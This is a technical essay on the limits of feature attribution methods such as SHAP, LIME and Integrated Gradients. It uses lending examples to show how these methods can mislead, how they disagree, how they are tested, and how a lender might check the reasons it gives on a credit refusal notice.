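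SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tables, probably because they measure what happens close to the input, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments included no tree models, although most tabular work relies on them. The test of direction also treated a higher SHAP value as a sign that increasing the feature would help, which isn't how SHAP defines its values. The result is therefore evidence against a common way of reading SHAP, but it doesn't show that the software calculates its values wrongly.

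### Asking the model directly

The theorem applies only to people who have to rely on the scores. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the new output. For a specific question, such as whether an applicant would pass with another $5,000 of income, one run is enough.

A broader question takes more runs. Suppose someone wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the smallest change worth detecting is ε, then n random trials will detect an effect with a probability of at least

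1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows quickly when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. That is still fewer than the 100,000 or so runs KernelSHAP needs to test every subset of ten features against 100 background rows.

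Testing one feature at a time can still miss features that the model uses. In the income-or-guarantor model, removing either advantage from the applicant who has both changes nothing, and only removing both shows that the model uses them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a related problem inside a language model. Researchers scored the model's internal features with SHAP and other attribution methods, then intervened on the features to measure their effects. In one part of the model, the methods' rankings agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but matched the measured effects poorly. Deleting a feature also seemed to change many others, each by too little to detect. An intervention with no visible effect is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

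### Do tree models escape the problem?

Limiting a tree's complexity helps in theory, though perhaps not much in practice. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the applicant's own prediction did not already rule out. The paper proves that marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a depth limit.

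An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of other people into tiny leaves of their own that contain no such cases, then predict anything for them without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Seeing more applicants' SHAP values doesn't help, because a deep enough tree can leave those values unchanged too. A tree with at most K questions on any path has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so with enough applicants it runs out of leaves.

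The positive result covers boosted-tree models because their depth is limited. But reproducing the sum of 1,000 trees of depth 6 can take a single tree of depth 6,000, and the limit on its outputs is then far too high to mean much. An explanation also counts as "informative" if it rules out anything at all, and Günther and colleagues say that an informative explanation may still be useless. The recipient also has to know the limit, and a rejected borrower won't know it.

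The negative result is only that SHAP values can't exclude any behaviour with certainty. They might still be evidence that some behaviours are less likely. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions are a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where someone can check a lead and drop it if it's wrong, but they object to using attributions where people need a reliable conclusion.

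### Credit for features that couldn't have mattered

Huang and Marques-Silva make a different objection, based on logic. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, meaning a set that would lose the guarantee if any value were removed. In the income-or-guarantor model, either a high income or a guarantor is enough for a score of 80, so both features are relevant for the applicant who has both.

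*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. A small, rather odd model does both at once:

| | No guarantor | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 80 |
| High income | 60 | 60 |

The applicant has a high income and a guarantor, and scores 60. With that income, the applicant would score 60 even without the guarantor. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 50. When income comes first, it raises the expected score from 50 to 60, and the guarantor adds nothing. When the guarantor comes first, it raises the expected score to 70, and income then lowers it to 60. Averaging the two orders gives 0 points for income and 10 for the guarantor.

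*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values were never meant to measure relevance in this sense. People with guarantors score 70 on average, compared with 50 for everyone, and the guarantor's attribution of 10 points reflects that difference. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the attributions still don't help someone who wants to know what would change the score. Dropping the guarantor would not change this applicant's score, while lowering their income would raise it to 80, even though income has an attribution of 0.

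The proofs show that such functions exist, but not how often trained models behave this way. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of these functions to future research. A lender would probably notice a model that rewarded a lower income, but might miss a similar pattern among forty features.

### What could a rejected applicant change?

A rejected applicant may care less about the reasons than about recourse, a change they could make to get a better decision. It seems reasonable to want explanations to point toward such a change whenever one exists, and to be robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no attribution method can meet both requirements.

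Suppose a lender approves loans of up to $10,000 and secured loans of $30,000 or more, but nothing in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to $12,000. Someone who wants $17,000 has to ask for less, and someone who wants $23,000 has to ask for more. A negative score means "ask for less" and a positive one means "ask for more". If the score changes smoothly between $17,000 and $23,000, it must pass through zero. An applicant at that point would learn nothing from the explanation, although either asking for less or asking for more would work.

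Van Erven thought of another example after the Dutch railways rejected his travel-card photograph and he couldn't work out why. In it, a program rejects photographs with too little contrast between the person and the background. Darkening the background of one rejected picture would have got it accepted, but the gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave every pixel a score of zero.

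A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a similar case that would have been approved, such as "you would have been approved if you had asked for $10,000". This provides recourse as long as the change is within the applicant's reach, but a small difference between applicants can greatly change the explanation. The nearest approved amount is $10,000 for someone who wants $19,900 and $30,000 for someone who wants $20,100. Fokkema and colleagues consider recourse more important than robustness here, and suggest giving people several options instead of one, which could show both applicants both amounts.

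Counterfactuals also have limits. If software guarantees that it has found the nearest approved case, the applicant also learns that no smaller change would work. Günther and colleagues point out that practical tools use approximate searches without this guarantee, so the applicant learns only that one specific set of values would be approved. A complicated model that would approve someone at an income of $65,000 might still refuse them at $66,000. The lender can check by running the model on the change the applicant plans to make.

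Changing one feature may also change others. A better-paid job at a new company raises an applicant's income but resets their time with their current employer to zero, and a counterfactual that changes only income would miss this. Fokkema and colleagues' definition of recourse can include a causal model of how actions affect features, but someone has to supply that model. US refusal notices list the main reasons for a decision but don't have to include advice on how to get a different one.

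### From the model to the world

You can correctly forecast the model's output and still learn nothing about what will happen to the borrower. Suppose repayment depends only on family wealth, which the lender doesn't record. Half of applicants come from wealthy families. Of these, 90% repay and 80% have a guarantor, compared with 50% and 20% of the others.

Among applicants with a guarantor, 82% repay (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). Among those without one, 58% do. An accurate model that knows only about guarantors will predict these two figures, and the average prediction is 70%. For an applicant with a guarantor:

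- The SHAP value of the guarantor is 82 − 70 = 12 percentage points.
- Removing the guarantor would lower the model's prediction by 82 − 58 = 24 points.
- Removing the guarantor would lower the real chance of repayment by 0 points.

Having a guarantor does help predict who repays, so the model is correct to use it. But if the lender advised people to find a guarantor, doing so would raise their predicted chance of repaying without raising their actual chance.

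Researchers also treat explanations of a model as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business papers that relied on SHAP (94% of them) or LIME (13%), and collected examples where the papers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data. Some wrote that a positive SHAP value shows that a variable has "a facilitative effect" on the outcome. Others recommended choosing features whose average SHAP value is positive. That advice fails even as a way to find the features the model relies on, because if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's marginal SHAP values average exactly zero over the background rows, however strong the effect is.

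The researchers also tested the practice on simulated loan data, where they knew each feature's true effect and could compare it with the SHAP and LIME explanations. They looked for conditions that improved the match and tried remedies, including on real loans. The remedies helped, but the researchers concluded that drawing inferences about data from these explanations is often inappropriate. They recommend using the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

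An explanation can fail to match the true effects for two reasons. The model may not have learned the real relationship, or it may have learned it but the attribution divides credit among the features in a way that hides it, which often happens when features are correlated. Better predictions can help only with the first problem, and not always, as the guarantor example shows.

*Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* had similar results with simulated data on people's lifetime exposures and later disease. SHAP did well when the link between exposure and disease was simple. As the links became more complex, it often identified variables that didn't fit the true causal pathway.

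Published medical research seems to show the same habit as business research. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* says that people often read important features as causes of disease, and that authors may describe them that way without realising it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported explanations, most often from SHAP. The explanations usually ranked features for the whole model, and few studies connected them to a treatment decision.

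Treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, was one of the commonly highlighted features. Doctors give these drugs to very ill patients, so a model could reasonably use them as a sign of danger. Someone who read the ranking as a list of causes might conclude that the drugs were killing people. Negative scores can lead to the opposite mistake. Martin and Haufe note that a feature can get a negative score because it reduces the risk, or only because it helps the model use another feature, and the score alone doesn't show which.

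*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that the high SHAP importance of embryo quality isn't evidence that improving it would change the chance of a live birth. None of these works counts how many medical papers treat SHAP importance as such evidence, so it's unclear whether the mistake is less common in medicine than in business research.

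### Testing a claim about the world

The most direct way to find out whether guarantors improve repayment is to run an experiment. The lender could offer a free guarantee scheme to a random half of its applicants and compare how many in each half repay. Because the split is random, family wealth would be about the same in both halves. In the example above, the lender would find no difference in repayment, despite the guarantor's SHAP value of 12 points.

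Experiments are often too slow, expensive or unethical to run, especially in medicine. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of machine learning in the genetics of brain disorders, recommends causal machine learning when researchers have only observational data. In this approach, researchers first define the effect they want to measure and draw a graph of what they think causes what. They then check the assumptions behind the graph, choose a model that can adjust for confounders (common causes such as family wealth), and test how much the answer depends on those choices.

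To adjust for family wealth, the lender would compare applicants from similarly wealthy families. Among applicants from wealthy families, 90% repay with or without a guarantor, and among the others 50% do, so the apparent benefit of a guarantor disappears. But the lender can make this comparison only if it has recorded family wealth. It can't tell from the SHAP values that the column is missing, because they divide the prediction only among the features the model has.

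## What should one do when tools disagree, and how can an attribution be checked?

When two tools disagree about a prediction, one should first check whether they measure the same thing. Often they don't, in which case both can be right and a third tool can't settle the disagreement. One can usually test a specific claim, such as that income mattered most, by running the model. Researchers have also devised general tests for attribution methods, but each can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

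### How often do tools disagree?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Of the 25 interviewees, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, so they counted it as a disagreement if two tools picked different ones. Nineteen also looked at whether a feature had the same sign in both explanations. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards the refusal of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. Eighteen looked at the order of the top features, and 16 at the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 said that scores from different tools weren't comparable as numbers, so they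 wouldn't count 40 points from one tool and 50 from another as a disagreement.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one tool lists income, debt and age as an applicant's top three features, and another lists debt, income and postcode. The lists share two of their three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Their rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both. Two more measures also require the signs to match, and the last two compare the order of all the features or of a few that the user cares about.

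Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler gradient methods: the plain gradient; Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value; and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means two methods rank the features in the same order, 0 means their rankings are unrelated, and a negative number means their rankings are partly opposite.

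| Data | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, 7 features | All 15 pairs | Negative rank correlation for some defendants in 14 pairs |
| News stories | All 15 pairs | Fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank, for most pairs |
| News stories | LIME with the other five | Average rank correlation of 0.27 |
| News stories | KernelSHAP with the other five | Average rank correlation of 0.11 |
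| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

Sampling noise can't explain much of this, because the researchers used enough samples that adding more made little difference. The high agreement on image regions is probably due in part to how few regions each photograph had.

The level of agreement also depends on how it is measured. For the defendants, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would share 3.6 features on average, so a feature agreement of 0.71 would be no better than chance. Rank agreement can understate similarity, because it counts two nearly tied features that swap places as a complete mismatch. Agreement was higher on a measure that gave partial credit for near matches. The gradient methods don't work on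 tree models, so most of the comparisons on tabular data involved neural networks or logistic regression.

In a second study, 25 people, including 13 academics, each saw five pairs of conflicting explanations for a neural network's predictions about defendants. Participants who noticed a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends".

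About a third of the reasons participants gave were about a method's theory or how new it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence about which explanation described the model in question.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between tools in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the tool with the better documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve a disagreement, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

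### Why good methods give different answers

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model near the input with a linear model. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the approximation's error.

They can therefore disagree even about a linear model. Suppose a lender uses

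score = 2·income + 5·years

where income is in thousands of dollars and years is time in the current job. An applicant who earns $60,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 135. The plain gradient gives 2 for income and 5 for years, so years ranks first. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives 120 and 15, so income ranks first. Both are correct: another year would add more points than another $1,000, but most of this applicant's points came from income.

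Han and colleagues recommend that people with continuous data use methods that recover a linear model's coefficients, here 2 and 5. This suits someone interested in small changes, but someone who wants to know where the points came from needs 120 and 15. They also proved that if a model is too complicated for a linear one to match, an explanation that fits well for one set of altered inputs will fit badly for another, so no method can be best for every purpose.

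*GRANITE* (2026) describes two common sources of disagreement: how a method divides interactions and how it treats correlated features. It proposes splitting the data into regions where these choices matter little. In the original lending model, high income adds 50 points for everyone with low debt and 30 for everyone with high debt, so there is no interaction left to divide within either group.

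Another difference is that LIME's linear model has an intercept, which can absorb a general rise or fall in the predictions. In Patel's experiment with age bands, changes in SHAP's score for age correlated with changes in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was only about 0.10, though sampling noise may partly explain this.

Agreement between methods does not prove they are right, because similar methods can share a fault. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but these do nearly the same calculation. LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on impossible combinations of features, so both can give misleading attributions for a model that behaves well only on those combinations.

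Sarpong and Commey suggest four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. One may be explaining log-odds and the other a probability.
2. Compare their baselines and value functions.
3. Rerun each method with many more samples to see how much of the difference is approximation error.
4. If the first three steps don't account for the difference, report that the methods disagree.

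Many disagreements will end at the second step. The user then has to decide which comparison fits the question.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

The deletion test removes features in order of their scores, and the insertion test adds them back. Neither requires knowing the right answer, and both are still common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines them into a single score and uses two kinds of replacement for removed features, because the results can depend on that choice.

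The linear credit model shows why. Replacing income with zero lowers the applicant's score by 120 points, while replacing years with zero lowers it by 15, so Integrated Gradients does better on this version of the test. If equal amounts of random noise are added to the two features instead, the noise in years changes the score more because years has the larger coefficient, so the plain gradient does better. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the result depends on the replacement for linear models in general. They also tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the replacement, so a developer could choose a replacement that makes a favourite method win.

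The same problem affects tests that use the size of the scores as well as their order. Infidelity, for example, is the average squared difference between the change an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. The table compares two explanations of the applicant who scored 80 in the original lending model.

| Advantage removed | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by SHAP | Fall predicted by LIME (narrow width) |
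|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Low debt | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 80 |

If the test removes one advantage at a time, LIME has no error and SHAP has a squared error of 100 each time. If it removes both together, SHAP has no error and LIME has a squared error of 400.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. Some of that drop must come from how strange the images look to the model rather than from lost information. The insertion test gives steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score comes from the most unnatural images. None of the existing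 replacements they tested both removed information and kept the images reasonably natural.

Tests on tables have the same difficulty, since replacing only one of several correlated features can create a borrower who couldn't exist.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests whether predictions and explanations change consistently, both within one model and across several similarly good ones. The method doesn't need a known answer, but its results depend on how much it alters the inputs.

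### Retraining without the top features

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of strange inputs by training a new model on the altered data. If a method has found the important pixels, deleting them should lower the new model's accuracy more than deleting random ones does. A network retrained on only a random 10% of each photograph's pixels was right 63.53% of the time.

They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the useless features, which made a terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had deleted all 12 useless features. On photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion, and the only methods that did better were some that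 combined many noisy estimates.

However, retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier example with two identical job columns, deleting the form column and retraining does not reduce accuracy, so an attribution that correctly gives that column all the credit will fail the test. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) reports a similar result for wine quality. Deleting alcohol, the top feature according to SHAP, caused no sharp loss of accuracy, apparently because density was also related to quality.

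*Local MDI+* (2025) compares attribution methods for tree models by retraining. It keeps only the top features of each row, retrains a random forest and measures how well the new forest predicts. The paper concludes that the winning method finds more predictive features. The test can support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the original forest relied on those features.

For images, retraining also gives some explanations better scores because of their shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps, which can't add any information about the model. The blurred versions scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. In another experiment, on photographs of birds, the retrained model was 71% accurate after the researchers deleted half the pixels at random, but only 28% after they deleted a single random rectangle of the same size. The rectangle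 would have scored as a far better explanation, even though neither deletion depended on the model.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that versions of the retraining test that mislead on their own can still be informative when read together. A lender could easily try the test on a tree model, which takes little time to retrain, but a small loss of accuracy may only mean that another column contains the same information.

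### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend at all on what a model has learned. They replaced an image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. If a heatmap stays the same through either change, it can't explain anything the network learned from the data.

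Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which marks broad regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation and a method based on it failed, and their heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several layers, but the signs of the scores had changed so much that the signed rankings were almost unrelated to the original ones.

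Passing the randomisation test means little by itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that random noise gets an excellent score, because one set of noise never resembles the next. Failing isn't conclusive either. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, a correct heatmap will leave the lake blank even after the upper layers are randomised. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test, but clearly beat Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect. They advise against ranking methods by the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this.

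Most of this evidence comes from images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did respond to changes in the weights. Sarpong and Commey collected published results, but none were for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP. These tools would probably pass, because they calculate their scores from the model's predictions.

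The test could still help a lender catch mistakes in its software. The lender would shuffle the repayment records, retrain the model and explain its predictions for the same applicants again. If the explanations hardly changed, the program might be explaining an old copy of the model.

### Data with a known answer

An explanation is easier to judge when the correct one is known, so researchers build test cases in which they know at least part of the answer. The simplest test case is a model defined by a known formula. A practitioner can program the original lending model, explain the applicant who scored 80 against the applicant who scored 20, and check that SHAP returns 40 and 20. This takes minutes and can reveal a mislabelled column or the wrong background dataset.

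Artificial data are harder to use, because knowing which feature determined the labels doesn't tell you which feature the model uses. If the job columns from the form and from payroll are identical, a simulation might generate repayments from the form column while the trained model relies on the payroll one. Sarpong and Commey describe a better procedure that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. The researcher adds a word that gives away the label to the training texts, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and then checks whether the attribution ranks it near the top. The test should also include a model that doesn't rely on the word, since the heatmaps in the hospital-tag experiments often highlighted tags that the model ignored.

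Even this doesn't establish what the exact scores should be, because those scores also depend on the value function. A planted signal can show that a tool misses something obvious, but a tool that finds a giveaway word may still miss a subtler pattern in real data.

### Asking an expert

Practitioners most often check explanations against expert knowledge, though almost a quarter of those surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues did not evaluate faithfulness at all. Experts judge an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, so their opinion is a poor way to choose between tools that disagree. One participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues noticed that an explanation gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. A team that rejected the explanation for that reason would have discarded evidence that an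 auditor needs to investigate. Experts are more useful for deciding which scores look odd enough to test.

Tests that compare explanations with human annotations have the same weakness. Attribution methods that do well on deletion tests often miss the words that people mark as evidence. The methods may be wrong, or the model may not be using those words.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several tests and reporting where the tests disagree, because the method that scores best on one often doesn't on another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found in fraud and credit cases that explanations with good scores aren't always clear to people.

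### Should the lender use a glass-box model instead?

A lender could avoid many of these checks by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong about some cases. She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data is a table of meaningful features.

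Günther and colleagues have since conjectured that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if the model is already simple, which supports her case. The original lending model is simple enough that anyone who has its formula can see the 20-point interaction, so they don't have to argue about whether income or debt deserves the credit.

One reply is that more complicated models can predict better. Krishna and colleagues report the accuracy of the models they used for their comparison:

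| Model | Defendants | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75% | 65% |
| Neural network | 73% | 64% |
| Boosted trees | 79% | 70% |
| Random forest | 79% | 73% |

Logistic regression, the only readable model of the four, slightly beat the neural network on both datasets, but the tree models were more accurate than either. The largest gap between logistic regression and a tree model was eight percentage points on German Credit, or only 16 of the 200 people in the test set. A GAM might close some of the gap. In Kaur and colleagues' census task, the GAM was almost as accurate as the boosted trees. A lender can check whether this holds for its own data by training both kinds of model on it.

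The other reply is that a readable version may not exist. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible, but they say nobody knows how to build a readable large language model, so explanation methods are often the only tools available. A bank that has bought a scoring model from a vendor may also have to rely on these methods.

Glass-box models still have some of the old problems. Many data scientists misread the GAM plots in Kaur and colleagues' studies, and nobody can take in hundreds of curves at once. If two columns are nearly identical, a glass-box model may arbitrarily give almost all the weight to one of them. But people read the model itself, so they don't have to check whether a separate explanation matches it.

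### Checking an explanation of a credit decision

Suppose a lender wants to tell a refused applicant that low income was the main reason. Its boosted-tree model behaves like the original lending model, except that it has two income columns, one from the application form and one from payroll records:

score = 20 + 15·form + 15·payroll + 10·debt + 10·form·debt + 10·payroll·debt

As before, the debt feature is 1 when debt is low. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 75. This applicant, who has high debt and a low income in both columns, scores 20.

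The lender should first state which question it is asking, because "Why did we refuse this person?" could mean "Which factors put the score below those of people we approved?" or "What change would have led us to approve the loan?" A US refusal notice has to address the first question. The lender also needs to confirm that the model made the decision, since SHAP can't explain a loan officer's reasons.

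The next step is to choose the baseline. The CFPB accepts a comparison with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In this example, those people all have high incomes, low debt and a score of 80, so there are 60 points to explain.

The lender then groups correlated features, ideally before looking at any scores, so that nobody can pick the groups to get a convenient reason.

| Feature | SHAP value, separate columns | SHAP value, income grouped |
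|---|---|---|
| Income on the form | −20 | |
| Income on payroll | −20 | |
| Income, both columns | | −40 |
| Debt | −20 | −20 |

Grouping the income columns puts income clearly first among the reasons. When the columns are scored separately, three reasons tie, and a little noise would determine which came first.

The lender can check whether that lead is stable by running TreeSHAP with five different samples of the people who just passed. These people differ, so the scores depend on which of them are in the background dataset. If income comes first every time but debt and length of employment swap places, the lender can be fairly confident about the first reason and should treat the other two as tied. It doesn't need to retrain the model, because the question is about the model that refused this applicant.

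Finally, the lender tests the claim on the model, changing both income columns together to avoid an impossible applicant.

| Change | New score | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| High income in both columns | 50 | No |
| Low debt | 30 | No |
| High income and low debt | 80 | Yes |

Income makes a larger difference than debt, which supports giving income as the main reason. But the lender can't say that a higher income would have led to approval, because that change alone raises the score only to 50. If lowering the debt had raised the score more, the lender would need to find out why before sending the notice.

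LIME with a narrow width would give about 30 for income and 10 for debt here, because it measures changes from the applicant's own position. SHAP gives −40 and −20 because it measures how far the applicant falls short of people who passed. The numbers and signs differ, but both sets of results are consistent with the same model.

Testing one applicant is not enough to validate the procedure. Before using it for every notice, the lender should run the same test on a few hundred refused applicants and count how often the group with the most negative SHAP value also makes the largest difference. The exceptions may reveal interactions that the notices would misdescribe.

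The lender should also keep a record of its choices. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for this. Their one-paragraph example for a TreeSHAP credit model lists the output, the 14 features, the background of 1,000 training rows, the value function and the test results, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. With a record like this, an auditor could repeat the calculation if the applicant challenged the decision.
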